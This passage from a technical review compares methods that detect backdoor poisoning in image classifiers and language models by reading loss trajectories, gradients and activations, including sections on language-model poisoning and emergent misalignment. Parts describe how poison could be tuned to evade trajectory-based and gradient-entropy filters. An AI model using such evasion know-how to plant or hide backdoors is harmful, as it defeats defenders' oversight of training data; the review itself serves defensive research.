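The transformation spreads out probabilities close to 1. Suppose that over three epochs the model assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.98 and 0.99 to a clean text, and 0.98, 0.999 and 0.9995 to a poisoned one. The plain averages are 0.957 and 0.993, which are easy to confuse. The averages of the transformed values are about 53 and 1,017.

This matters most for a difficult attack called LWS, which has no fixed trigger word and instead replaces words with synonyms in a learned pattern. He and colleagues tried each score as the starting point for their full filter on QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question. The filter wrongly removed 88% of the clean texts when it used plain averages, but only 0.5% when it used the transformed score.

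Even the better score separates only some of the poisoned texts from the clean ones. When He and colleagues plotted the film reviews, the highest scores belonged to poisoned texts, but poisoned and clean texts overlapped in a range below that. In a preliminary test with rare words such as "tq" as triggers, poisoned texts could be reliably identified only in the top 5% of scores. Since 20% of the texts were poisoned, the top 5% could contain at most a quarter of them.

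SEEP therefore uses the top 1% as seeds for a search. It represents each text by the trained model's activations in the last hidden layer, adds the five nearest neighbours of every seed, and repeats the search from the new texts until the texts it finds no longer resemble the seeds. It then removes all the collected texts and trains a new model on the rest.

To see what the neighbour search contributes, He and colleagues removed the same number of texts using training records alone. When the trigger was a fixed sentence ("I watched this movie"), this worked almost as well as the full method, cutting attack success on the film reviews to 4.1% rather than 2.3%. Against LWS, attack success was 95.6% with training records alone and 29.4% with the full method. He and colleagues suggest that the model needs more training steps to connect the synonyms with the label, so the poisoned texts don't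 stand out in three epochs.

The 29.4% is only 7 points above the baseline, since a model trained on clean data already misclassifies 22.4% of those test texts. The result was weaker on OLID, a set of offensive tweets, where LWS still succeeded 76.9% of the time, compared with 49.6% for a clean model.

### Where the rule holds and where it fails

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with three attacks at various poisoning rates and trigger strengths. For Blend and SIG, the loss on poisoned images usually fell much faster than the loss on clean ones, and more poison or a stronger trigger widened the difference. With BadNets, however, the model learned the poisoned images more slowly than the clean ones, although the backdoor eventually worked.

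This seems to contradict the 2021 experiment, in which BadNets was one of the fast attacks. A likely explanation is data augmentation, the routine random cropping and flipping of images during training. *BackdoorBench* suggests that the small patch doesn't survive augmentation well enough for the model to learn it quickly. Li and colleagues had switched augmentation off while they looked for poison. If this explanation is right, a monitor that watches an ordinary training run may miss a simple patch that a trial run without augmentation would reveal.

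The network type and detector settings matter too. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) tested Anti-Backdoor Learning with 10% poison. They tried six thresholds for each attack and reported the best result. After the defense, WaNet, which slightly warps the image, had a success rate of 4.1% on a small network but 55.8% on ResNet-18. Blend's success rate was 6.6% with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and almost 100% with the larger ResNet-34 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories. These figures cover isolation and unlearning together, so they don't show which stage failed. They are also optimistic, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure which threshold works best.

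Results for the same attack can differ widely between research groups. Zhao and Wressnegger report a final attack success rate of 6.3% for Anti-Backdoor Learning against the Dynamic attack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 10% poison, whereas Zhu and colleagues report 94.2%. Choosing the best threshold for each attack may explain part of the gap, and differences in how the two groups implemented the attack could also matter.

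Zhao and Wressnegger conclude that no fixed threshold on the loss can precisely separate poisoned images from clean ones, since some clean images always have a loss as low as the poisoned ones. Their method, HARVEY, uses fast learning only to make an initial split. It trains a model normally for 20 epochs and treats the half of the dataset with the lowest loss as suspect. A second model then learns the suspect half and unlearns the other half. HARVEY redraws the boundary between the two groups after each of 20 rounds, so the second model gradually specializes in the backdoor. An image counts as suspect when this model gives its label a probability of more than one half. An extra check returns some clean images to the training set before HARVEY trains the final model from scratch.

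On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, HARVEY found between 98.5% and 100% of the poison in six attacks, and the final attack success rates were all below 1.3%. It also threw away several thousand clean images, which reduced accuracy only slightly. The whole procedure took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training.

Detection can fail in a different way when developers take an existing network and train only its last few layers on new data, which is a common practice. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) compared this with fine-tuning the whole network, using a detector that makes the model forget clean data so that poison stands out. Fine-tuning the whole network produced a clear boundary between poisoned and clean examples, but when only a three-layer classification head was trained, many clean examples had losses as low as the poisoned ones.

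### Low poisoning rates

The rule is least reliable when poison is rare, which is also when the average loss is least useful. For the Blend attack, *BackdoorBench* counted how often the model forgot an image, meaning that it classified the image correctly in one epoch and wrongly in the next. The model forgot poisoned images less often than clean ones only when there was enough poison and the trigger was strong enough. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the gradients of the poisoned images were large and pointed in similar directions, but there were too few of them to dominate the updates.

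Isolation can fail completely as the poisoning rate drops. In the *BackdoorBench* test of a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, all 500 images that Anti-Backdoor Learning isolated were poisoned when the rate was 10%, but none were when it was 5%. This may be partly because the poison in a clean-label attack all lies in the target class, which makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10. A rate of 10% therefore covers the entire class, and the model never sees that label without the trigger. At 5%, half of the class is clean, so the model can also learn the label from ordinary features.

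He and colleagues tested lower rates with the synonym attack. The figures are attack success rates in per cent:

| Poisoning rate | Film reviews: no defence | Film reviews: Anti-Backdoor Learning | Film reviews: SEEP | QNLI: no defence | QNLI: Anti-Backdoor Learning | QNLI: SEEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83.9 | 82.0 | 26.3 | 95.1 | 93.9 | 29.6 |
| 5% | 94.2 | 94.1 | 21.3 | 98.2 | 0.2 | 13.8 |
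| 10% | 96.5 | 96.2 | 17.6 | 98.8 | 0.1 | 16.1 |
| 20% | 97.7 | 97.5 | 29.4 | 99.2 | 0.2 | 15.6 |

On QNLI, Anti-Backdoor Learning removed the backdoor almost perfectly at a 5% poisoning rate but hardly at all at 1%. He et al. attribute the failure to the method's first step, which picked the wrong examples as poison. On the film reviews it failed at every rate, so a low poisoning rate isn't the only difficulty. SEEP was much more consistent, although on QNLI it also did worst at 1%.

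Some results at 1% are more encouraging. In their tests on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues reduced the success of BadNets from 99.5% to 3.0% and of Dynamic from 99.9% to 13.4%, again by combining isolation and unlearning. The side branch of Zhu and colleagues also kept attack success low in most cases, but clean accuracy fell somewhat for BadNets and Blend, whose poisoned images were harder to tell from easily learned clean ones at this rate.

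All of these rates are high for language-model pretraining. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used contain about 420,000 tokens, or roughly one in every 600,000 tokens of a 260-billion-token run.

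## Experiments that compare whole loss trajectories

A low early loss reveals only poison that a model learns quickly, but models learn some poison slowly. Alex and colleagues plotted the average loss trajectory for seven attacks on CIFAR-10, one attack at a time. All seven differed from the clean trajectories, but the network learned some poisoned images faster than clean ones and others more slowly. With Narcissus, the loss on poisoned images was above the clean loss until epoch 10 and below it afterwards, so a monitor that picked out the lowest losses at epoch 5 would have missed the attack.

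The poisoning rate also affects how hard poisoned images are to learn. When an attack blended faint random noise into images and changed their labels, these images were harder for the network to learn than clean ones at low poisoning rates and easier at high rates. A likely reason is that a few examples teach the network little about the noise, so it first has to fit labels that contradict the images. Alex and colleagues conclude that earlier claims about fast and slow learning were each correct for the attacks they covered but incomplete.

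The same attack can produce different loss trajectories in different laboratories. Gao and colleagues also put 25 Narcissus images into CIFAR-10, but in their run the loss on those images stayed above the clean loss for all 400 epochs. They trained a ResNet-18 on batches of 4 images, while Alex and colleagues trained a larger ResNet-50 on batches of 128, which may explain the difference.

Gao and colleagues found that networks learned partial backdoors slowly too. A partial backdoor works only on inputs from one class. In their experiment, a white square made the network classify aeroplanes as cars, and the attacker also added "cover" images from other classes that had the square but kept their correct labels. The network therefore had to learn the combination of square and aeroplane, and its loss on the poisoned images was often higher than on clean ones.

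*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) criticises the original fast-learning result for covering mainly early training and for not considering different types of attack. The second criticism is a little unfair because Li and colleagues reported differences between attacks, although they still looked only for low loss.

### Distance from known clean examples

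BaDLoss looks for trajectories that are unusual in either direction. The defender includes 250 examples known to be clean in the training set and trains for 30% of the planned epochs, which is 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. At the end of each epoch, the program computes the loss of every example without changing the weights. It then gives example $i$ the score

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{g \,\in\, N(i)} \ln\left(\lVert s_i - g \rVert_2 + 10^{-8}\right)$$

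where $s_i$ is the loss trajectory of the example and $N(i)$ contains the 50 clean reference trajectories closest to it. The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance: take the difference between the two losses at each epoch, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. The tiny constant prevents a logarithm of zero. The defender removes the 40% of examples with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

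In an invented example with three epochs, the reference set has three images, with trajectories (1.6, 1.3, 1.1), (1.4, 1.0, 0.8) and (1.9, 1.6, 1.5), and the score uses the nearest two.

| Image | Loss trajectory | Distances to the nearest two | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean image | 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 | 0.24 and 0.24 | −2.81 |
| Hard clean image | 2.1, 1.9, 1.8 | 0.47 and 1.05 | −0.71 |
| Poison learned slowly | 2.6, 2.4, 2.1 | 1.22 and 1.79 | 0.78 |
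| Poison learned quickly | 0.9, 0.05, 0.02 | 1.33 and 1.79 | 0.87 |

Both poisoned images score higher than both clean ones. A rule based on low loss would have caught the last image but ranked the slowly learned one least suspicious of the four.

### One attack or several at once

Anyone can put images on the web, so a scraped dataset may contain poison from several unrelated attackers. Alex and colleagues therefore planted up to seven backdoors in one dataset, each with its own images. The network learned them all, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Some attacks were more effective in combination. On GTSRB, an attack that changed a single pixel succeeded 1% of the time on its own, but 93% of the time when the other attacks were present.

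The table gives average attack success rates in per cent. Imagenette is a ten-category subset of ImageNet with about 9,500 training images.

| Dataset | Attacks | No defence | Anti-Backdoor Learning | BaDLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One at a time | 79.2 | 81.3 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Seven together | 81.1 | 63.9 | 8.0 |
| GTSRB | One at a time | 74.4 | 45.5 | 32.7 |
| GTSRB | Six together | 89.2 | 86.2 | 10.3 |
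| Imagenette | One at a time | 74.0 | 71.0 | 13.1 |
| Imagenette | Five together | 72.8 | 32.8 | 19.2 |

On GTSRB, BaDLoss did much better against six attacks at once than against one, which is odd. It did not help against the wave-pattern attack alone, which had a success rate of 60.7% with the defence and 57.0% without it. When the other attacks were also present, BaDLoss reduced the wave-pattern attack's success rate to 1.8%. Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches each class for an unusually small trigger, did better against single attacks. It reduced their average success rate to 9.7% but had no effect on six together, since no class stands out as unusual when many of them contain a trigger.

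Chance may explain part of the GTSRB result. Alex and colleagues report results for the same BaDLoss settings in two tables, and the average success rate of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 is 8.0% in one and 11.4% in the other. Almost all of the difference comes from the random-noise attack, which succeeds 6.2% of the time in the first table and 29.7% in the second. Differences of a few points between defences therefore mean little.

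The amount of data BaDLoss has to discard is more worrying. About 8% of the CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, but removing the most suspicious 10% left average attack success at 82%, no better than doing nothing. Removing 20% of the images lowered the average to 60%, removing 30% lowered it to 33%, and removing 40% lowered it to 11%. Many clean images must therefore have stranger trajectories than many poisoned ones. Alex and colleagues chose the 40% threshold by looking at attack success on CIFAR-10, which a real defender could not measure, although they then used it unchanged on the other datasets.

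The method did work on the full ImageNet dataset of 1.2 million images, of which only 0.28% were poisoned. It cut average attack success from 88.6% to 15.6%. More than 99% of the images it discarded must have been clean, because all the poisoned images together would make up only 0.7% of them. The 18 million loss values recorded over 15 epochs took up only 72 megabytes.

BaDLoss discards a larger share of clean images from small classes than from large ones. In the GTSRB test with six attacks, it rejected 95.1% of the poisoned images, along with 25.5% of the clean images in the largest tenth of classes and 52.5% in the smallest tenth, where each class had about 140 images. Alex and colleagues expected this, since a network's loss on rare signs is more erratic. The reference set probably also contributes, because a random choice of 250 images would include only about one from a class that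 small. Alex and colleagues suggest choosing a fixed number of reference images from every class, but leave testing this to future work.

### Why Anti-Backdoor Learning did worse than in its own paper

On CIFAR-10 with one attack at a time, Anti-Backdoor Learning left the average attack success rate slightly higher than no defence did. By contrast, Li and colleagues had nearly eliminated the BadNets attack at a 1% poisoning rate.

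The main reason is probably that Alex and colleagues did not use the whole method. They found its unlearning stage unstable, so they deleted the 15% of images with the lowest loss and trained again from scratch. Deletion has to remove nearly all of the poison, whereas unlearning needs only a sample of it. In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) also used low loss as a filter. The filter caught 85.4% of the BadNets images when 5% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, but the 365 it missed still gave the retrained model an attack success rate of 88.6%.

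*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tested the complete Anti-Backdoor Learning defence, with poisoning rates close to the lowest at which each attack still worked. The defence reduced the success rate of BadNets from 100% to 7.7% and of Blend from 93.5% to 6.9%. But it failed against ISSBA, which hides a different invisible pattern in each image and still succeeded 99.6% of the time, and against Dynamic, which succeeded 95.8% of the time.

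Several other differences worked against Anti-Backdoor Learning. Alex and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the data for most attacks, and the network may learn the poison slowly at that rate. On CIFAR-10 they switched off random cropping and flipping only for BaDLoss's trial run, so Anti-Backdoor Learning probably ran with both on, which can slow the learning of a small patch. When several attacks are present, the attack with the lowest loss can also fill the whole quota of suspects. This may be why, in the test with seven attacks, Anti-Backdoor Learning cut Narcissus's success rate to 5.0% while the small patch still succeeded 94.0% of the time.

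### Telltale and the end of the trajectory

BaDLoss uses the first part of training. Telltale uses the last part and needs no clean reference set. It has four steps:

1. **Cut.** The defender trains a model as usual and watches the loss on held-out data. When that loss has barely changed for several epochs, the model has converged. Training continues for a set number of epochs, and Telltale keeps only the losses from this final stretch.
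2. **Compress.** A small network for sequences learns to turn each trajectory into a shorter list of numbers from which it can rebuild the original. The aim is to lose the random noise.
3. **Transform.** A Fourier transform rewrites each short list as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its height) and a phase (the position of its peaks), and Telltale uses both.
4. **Cluster.** An algorithm named DBSCAN groups points that lie close together and treats isolated points as outliers. It doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance, so a clean dataset can come out as a single group. When Gao and colleagues used an algorithm that always makes two groups, it wrongly flagged 51% of a clean dataset.

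The third step, a Fourier transform, had a large effect. Without it, detection fell to 83.3% and the false positive rate rose to 40.1%. Without the compression, the figures were 85.2% and 35.3%. It isn't obvious why the transform helps. It is exactly reversible, so it adds no information, and in its usual form it preserves the distances between trajectories up to a constant factor. The benefit must come from treating amplitude and phase as separate coordinates, which changes which examples count as close.

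The table shows the results of the full method on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Epochs used | Poisoned images found | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1% | 93–120 | 99.9% | 0.17% |
| Blend | 1% | 87–120 | 99.8% | 0.14% |
| WaNet | 5% | 96–120 | 97.3% | 0.22% |
| ISSBA | 1% | 96–120 | 97.2% | 0.23% |
| Partial backdoor | 1% | 86–120 | 97.4% | 0.31% |
| Narcissus | 0.05% | 378–400 | 96.0% | 0.61% |

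These false positive rates are far below those of BaDLoss, and most of the errors look harmless. Telltale missed 67 WaNet images, but the trained model did not assign 40 of them to the attacker's class, so it had learned little from those 40. The model misclassified 61 of the 104 clean images that Telltale flagged in that test, which suggests that many of them were noisy or confusing. For Narcissus, the rates imply that Telltale found 24 of the 25 poisoned images and flagged about 300 clean ones. That is a small loss for CIFAR-10, but at a false positive rate of 0.61%, a web-scale dataset would lose a great many documents.

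Telltale also found 99.2% of the poison, with a false positive rate of 0.18%, in an unbalanced version of GTSRB that had between 250 and 2,250 images per class. Gao and colleagues give only the overall rate, but a rate that low means small classes can't have lost many images unless nearly all the errors fell on one or two of them. The method found at least 94% of the poison in tests on speech, film reviews and short questions, and all of it when the model estimated people's ages from photographs. A loss trajectory exists for any of these tasks, which is an advantage over methods that depend on class labels.

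### ASSET and Confusion Training

Gao and colleagues compared Telltale with two methods that interfere with training to make the poison stand out. ASSET, by Pan and colleagues, uses a small clean set that needs no labels. It alternates between lowering a loss on the clean set and raising the same loss on the suspect dataset. The two steps roughly cancel for clean examples, which resemble the clean set, but nothing offsets the second step for poisoned examples, so they end up with a high loss.

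This simple version fails when poison is rare, because clean examples dominate the second step. It also fails when the model learns the poison slowly, because training has to continue for so long that the model memorises both sets. ASSET therefore adds an inner step, in which a small network uses the outputs of a model already trained on the poisoned data to select the most suspicious examples in each batch. The main procedure then raises the loss only on those examples.

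Confusion Training, by Qi and colleagues, also starts from a model trained on the poisoned data. It then continues training on that data, mixed with clean images that have random wrong labels. The labels change at every step, and the mislabelled images carry more weight. The model can no longer connect ordinary features with labels, but the link between trigger and label survives because none of the mislabelled images contain the trigger. Any example whose label the model still predicts is suspect. The procedure then repeats on the examples with the lowest loss, so the share of poison keeps rising, much as it does in the HARVEY method of Zhao and Wressnegger.

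Both methods did well in their own papers. Confusion Training found at least 96% of the poison for 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, with false positive rates of 3.5% or less. ASSET found between 91% and 100% for seven attacks. Gao and colleagues chose harder cases, and each cell gives first the share of poison found and then the false positive rate:

| Test on CIFAR-10 | ASSET | Confusion Training | Telltale |
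|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 90.7% / 1.5% | 12.0% / 8.3% | 95.5% / 0.6% |
| Partial backdoor, 2% poison | 73.4% / 37.5% | 96.8% / 2.4% | 97.6% / 0.5% |
| Adaptive attack | 65.3% / 24.6% | 93.5% / 4.9% | 95.3% / 2.0% |
| Clean data | – / 37.0% | – / 6.6% | – / 1.2% |

Pan and colleagues explain that Confusion Training fails on Narcissus because the optimised trigger resembles ordinary features of the target class. Random labels that break the link between those features and the class probably break the backdoor too. ASSET flags many examples even in clean datasets, possibly because its inner step selects the most suspicious examples in each batch whether or not any are poisoned. This is a serious fault in practice, since most datasets contain no deliberate poison and the defender would discard over a third of the data for no benefit.

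False positives also depend on the size of the reference set. Qi and colleagues report that Confusion Training wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images when it had 2,000 reference images, but 12.5% when it had 250, the number BaDLoss uses.

ASSET has a clear advantage in self-supervised learning, in which a model trains on images without labels. In one common version, the model learns to give similar internal representations to two altered copies of the same picture. A poisoned image then has no wrong label for the model to fit, and its loss depends partly on the other images in the batch. Pan and colleagues tried three attacks in this setting. ASSET found between 91% and 98% of the poison, while the low-loss rule found only 6%, 6% and 20%. Confusion Training can't run without labels. Only one attack was really effective, with a success rate of 81.4%, which ASSET reduced to 2.5%. Alex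 and colleagues tested their methods on labelled data, as did Gao and colleagues, so it is uncertain how well loss trajectories would work without labels.

### Poison that imitates clean data

Telltale's result against the adaptive attack in the comparison is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because the attack isn't designed to imitate clean loss trajectories. It adds cover images, splits the trigger into parts and makes the trigger fainter in training than in use, all to make poisoned images look like clean ones in the model's internal activations.

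Alex and colleagues describe attacks that would evade a comparison of loss trajectories. An attacker could adjust the strength of the trigger until the loss on poisoned images matched the average clean loss at every epoch, or could optimise the trigger by repeatedly training stand-in models. Alex and colleagues did not try this, and argue that it would take too many resources to be practical.

The computation that evasion requires offers little reassurance, because training a small image classifier many times doesn't take much. An attacker might even get part of the way just by adjusting the poisoning rate. If the random-noise attack is slower than clean data at low poisoning rates and faster at high ones, some rate in between should bring the two averages close together. The attacker's main difficulty is not knowing how the defender will train. Narcissus images produced one kind of trajectory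 in a ResNet-50 and another in a ResNet-18, so poison that imitates clean data in the attacker's own model may stand out in the defender's.

### The clearest signal comes too late to stop a run

Gao and colleagues cut off the early epochs because including them made detection worse:

| Attack | Found with full trajectory | Found with final part only | False positives with full trajectory | False positives with final part only |
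|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 90.2% | 99.9% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Partial backdoor | 89.0% | 97.3% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Narcissus | 84.0% | 96.0% | 4.3% | 0.6% |

A plausible explanation is that clean images differ greatly in difficulty, so their losses vary widely while the model is still learning them and make the poisoned images hard to distinguish. Most of that variation is gone once the model has converged, and Telltale can then use the small fluctuations that remain.

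So Telltale can raise an alarm only at the end of a run. If the BadNets backdoor works reliably from epoch 10, a cautious assumption given how fast the loss on such images can fall, the lead time is −110 epochs, because Telltale has its records only after epoch 120. Going back to a checkpoint from before epoch 10 would discard more than 90% of the training, which is hardly different from starting again. Stopping at convergence would not work either, because the method needs the 20 to 35 epochs that follow.

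The comparison doesn't show how well Telltale would do with only the first 10 or 20 epochs, because the full trajectory also includes the late ones. BaDLoss comes closer to testing this. It finds a signal using the first 30 epochs, but has to discard 40% of the data to act on it. The two papers used different networks and attacks, so their results are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that deciding earlier causes many more false alarms. A decision after 30 epochs is also still late if the model learns the backdoor in two epochs.

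Trajectory methods are better suited to cleaning a dataset with a trial model than to interrupting a run. BaDLoss adds about 30% to training compute, and Telltale at least doubles it if the trial is as long as the final run. ASSET and Confusion Training are also poorly suited to interrupting a run, since both need a model that has already trained on the poisoned data.

### Training that sees each example once

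BaDLoss and Telltale both need more than the single loss per document that a language-model run usually produces. The losses of different documents are also hard to compare because the model's loss falls throughout the run, so a document seen on the first day has a higher loss than a similar one seen on the last day.

Scoring documents again at saved checkpoints would supply the missing readings, but it would take a lot of compute. Alex and colleagues estimate that computing a loss without updating the weights takes about a third of the work of a normal training step. Scoring the entire dataset at three checkpoints would therefore take as much compute as the original run, and BaDLoss uses 30 readings on CIFAR-10. Scoring a random 1% of the documents at 30 checkpoints would add only 10% to the run's compute. If the dataset contained 250 poisoned documents, the number that Souly and colleagues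 needed for their backdoor, that sample would include two or three of them.

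## Experiments that read gradients and internal activations

A loss is one number, so a single reading reveals little about a document that the model sees only once. A single reading of the document's per-example gradient also shows in which direction the document pushes the weights. (In shared training, servers also compare gradients from different machines, which is a separate problem.)

### Direction as well as size

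Suppose a classifier with two weights, both initially zero, decides whether a picture shows a bird. One weight multiplies the amount of plumage in the picture. The other multiplies the brightness of the bottom right corner, where an attacker has pasted a white square onto a picture of an aeroplane. While both weights are zero, the classifier gives every picture a probability of one half of being a bird, so every picture labelled "bird" has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69.

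| Picture labelled "bird" | Plumage, corner | Loss | Push on the two weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean bird | 1.0, 0.0 | 0.69 | (0.50, 0.00) |
| Another clean bird | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.69 | (0.45, 0.10) |
| Aeroplane with white square | 0.0, 1.0 | 0.69 | (0.00, 0.50) |

A monitor that records only the loss can't tell these pictures apart. Researchers usually compare the directions of two gradients by computing their cosine similarity, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The gradients of the two clean bird pictures have a similarity of 0.98. The poisoned picture's gradient has a similarity of 0 with one of them and 0.22 with the other.

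Most of the information a gradient adds beyond the loss is in its direction, because its length largely follows the loss. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) proves that for a model with one output and a common kind of loss function, a lower loss always means a smaller gradient at that output.

Gradients are also very large. In a model with 7 billion weights, the gradient of one example takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so storing the gradients of a million examples would take 14 petabytes. Detection methods for large models therefore use only part of the gradient or compress it.

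### Early methods, mostly for images

In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) examined gradients during training. Their main test was a clean-label attack that alters 500 CIFAR-10 images very slightly, so that together they push the weights towards misclassifying one chosen photograph. When they trained a network from scratch, the attack needed only about 8% of those images to succeed. The gradients of these images moved away from those of the rest of their class along different paths, so after a few epochs they resembled neither the class's gradients nor one another.

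Their method, EPIC, looks for this isolation. After a warm-up of 10 to 30 epochs of ordinary training, it uses gradients to pick the most representative examples of each class and assigns every other example to the nearest one. It then drops any representative with no others assigned to it, and repeats the process every few epochs. Over 200 epochs, the version with the shortest warm-up lowered attack success from 45% to 2.3% and accuracy from 95.0% to 92.5%. By comparison, dropping the highest-loss examples removed more clean images and missed many of the effective poisoned ones.

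According to Yang and colleagues, the effective images become isolated before the attack takes hold, which would mean a positive lead time. They establish this order of events but don't measure the lead in epochs. EPIC also depends on poisoned examples differing from one another. Images that share a fixed patch may have similar gradients, as *BackdoorBench* found at low poisoning rates, and would then form a cluster that EPIC keeps. EPIC did reduce the success rate of one backdoor attack, Sleeper Agent, from 78.5% to 11.6%, but accuracy fell by six percentage points.

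Hammoudeh and Lowd worked backwards from a finished model. Their score estimates how much training example $i$ contributed to the model's answer on a particular test input:

$$\text{influence}(i) = \sum_{t} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\cos\left(g_i^{(t)},\, g_{\text{test}}^{(t)}\right)$$

The sum runs over saved checkpoints, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $b$ is the batch size, and the two $g$ terms are the gradients of the training example and the test input. Earlier estimators used the plain inner product, which hides poison that the model has learned well. Suppose the gradients are (0, 1) for the test input, (3, 0.5) for a clean example and (0, 0.01) for a poisoned one. The inner products with the test gradient are 0.5 and 0.01, so the clean example seems fifty times as influential. The cosines are 0.16 and 1, so the poisoned example ranks higher.

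One test used a training set of 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes mixed with 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". The zeros fully determined how the network classified other zeros, but only the cosine versions of the estimators, not the standard ones, consistently ranked them among the five most influential examples. Given a known target, the method also found nearly all of the 50 poisoned texts among about 67,000 used to fine-tune RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights.

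To find targets, the method looks for test inputs with an unusual number of very influential training examples. For a backdoor, the defender must already have an input containing the trigger. The search can explain an attack after someone has used it but can't give a positive lead time.

In *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023) took gradients with respect to a network's activations instead of its weights. These gradients show how the score for an image's label would change if each activation rose slightly. They point in similar directions for images in a clean class but spread out in the attacker's target class, because the network reaches that label from the trigger in some images and from ordinary features in others.

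The method finds classes with an unusually wide spread, then discards the images whose gradients point furthest from that of a known clean image. Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, mostly at a poisoning rate of 10%, it found 96.7% of the poisoned images with a false positive rate of 0.17%. The low-loss rule from Anti-Backdoor Learning found 43.5% with a false positive rate of 7.1%. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the method's detection rate was still around 90% for most attacks. But it needs a trial model that has already trained on the poisoned data, and it relies on class labels, which ordinary text doesn't have.

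### GradSentry: how widely a gradient spreads

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter designed to remove poisoned examples from a language model's fine-tuning data before fine-tuning starts. The filter scores each example separately, so it doesn't need a cluster of poisoned examples to compare.

For each example, GradSentry computes the gradient of one weight matrix, the last one in the model, which turns internal activations into scores for every token in the vocabulary. It keeps an eighth of the rows and an eighth of the columns. A standard operation, singular value decomposition, then rewrites the remaining matrix as a sum of simple patterns. The singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ give the strength of each pattern. GradSentry takes the largest $k = 16$ of them and computes

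$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{k} \sigma_l}, \qquad \bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \ln p_j$$

The result $\bar{H}$, the normalised spectral entropy, is close to 0 when one pattern dominates and 1 when all of them are equally strong. An example with four singular values instead of 16 shows the difference:

| Gradient | Singular values | Shares $p_j$ | Entropy before dividing by ln 4 | Normalised entropy |
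|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 9.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.168 | 0.12 |
| Spread out | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.280 | 0.92 |

Multiplying all the singular values by ten changes nothing, so an attacker can't hide a poisoned example just by making its gradient smaller.

Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to have higher entropy because they teach the model both the ordinary task and the link between trigger and response. GradSentry draws a smoothed histogram of the scores, finds the peaks nearest 0 and 1, and sets the threshold at the lowest point between them. If there aren't two clear peaks, it uses 0.7.

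The main tests used Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on four question-and-answer datasets. Four attacks each poisoned 10% of the data. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and attack success fell to zero. The table shows the results for an attack that uses rare words such as "cf" as triggers. The third column is calculated from the published detection scores.

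| Dataset | Attack success without defence | Clean examples removed, 10% poison | Clean examples removed, no poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 84.6% | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 99.5% | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| CoQA | 98.8% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| NQ | 97.8% | 0.56% | 0.58% |

On WebQA, nearly half of the examples that GradSentry removed were clean. But it found all the poisoned examples at every poisoning rate from 1% to 90%, while two competing methods based on clustering often failed in that range.

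The results depend heavily on the choice of matrix. When Zhao and colleagues used matrices from the middle of the network, the automatic threshold often flagged every example in the dataset. For some of those matrices, a threshold chosen by someone who knew which examples were poisoned would have worked well, but a defender doesn't know this.

The formula also suggests a simpler explanation for the strong results, which is that GradSentry may partly be measuring answer length. Each token that counts towards the loss adds only a rank-one matrix to the gradient. If the loss covers only the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, an answer of $T$ tokens has at most $T$ nonzero singular values, and its normalised entropy can't exceed $\ln T / \ln 16$. For six tokens the limit is 0.65, which is below the default threshold of 0.7. Correct answers to quiz questions are often just a name or a date,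 while all four attacks lengthen the answer by appending the same phrase inviting the user to click a link.

If so, a backdoor that replaces one short answer with another could escape, and long clean answers could cause false alarms. Zhao and colleagues tested an attack meant to evade the filter by adding ordinary sentences to the question and more of the correct answer before the malicious phrase. GradSentry still caught every poisoned example, but the responses still contained the phrase, so this test doesn't settle the matter. Zhao and colleagues leave attacks that directly minimise the entropy to future work.

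### Tracing harmful behaviour to its training data

Some training data cause harm without a trigger or a fixed response. In 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could also make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compare this to clean-label poisoning, because no single example contains the harmful behaviour that results. They asked whether gradients could connect the harmful answers to the insecure code.

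Their method, SimpleLoRIF, compresses gradients heavily. It reads only the last four blocks of the model, where a block is one of the repeated groups of layers that make up a language model. For each weight matrix in those blocks, it uses fixed random numbers to shrink the gradient to a grid of 32 by 32, then approximates the grid by the product of two lists, $u$ and $v$, of 32 numbers each. This reduces 1,024 numbers to 64. The similarity of a training example $x$ and a harmful answer $z$ is

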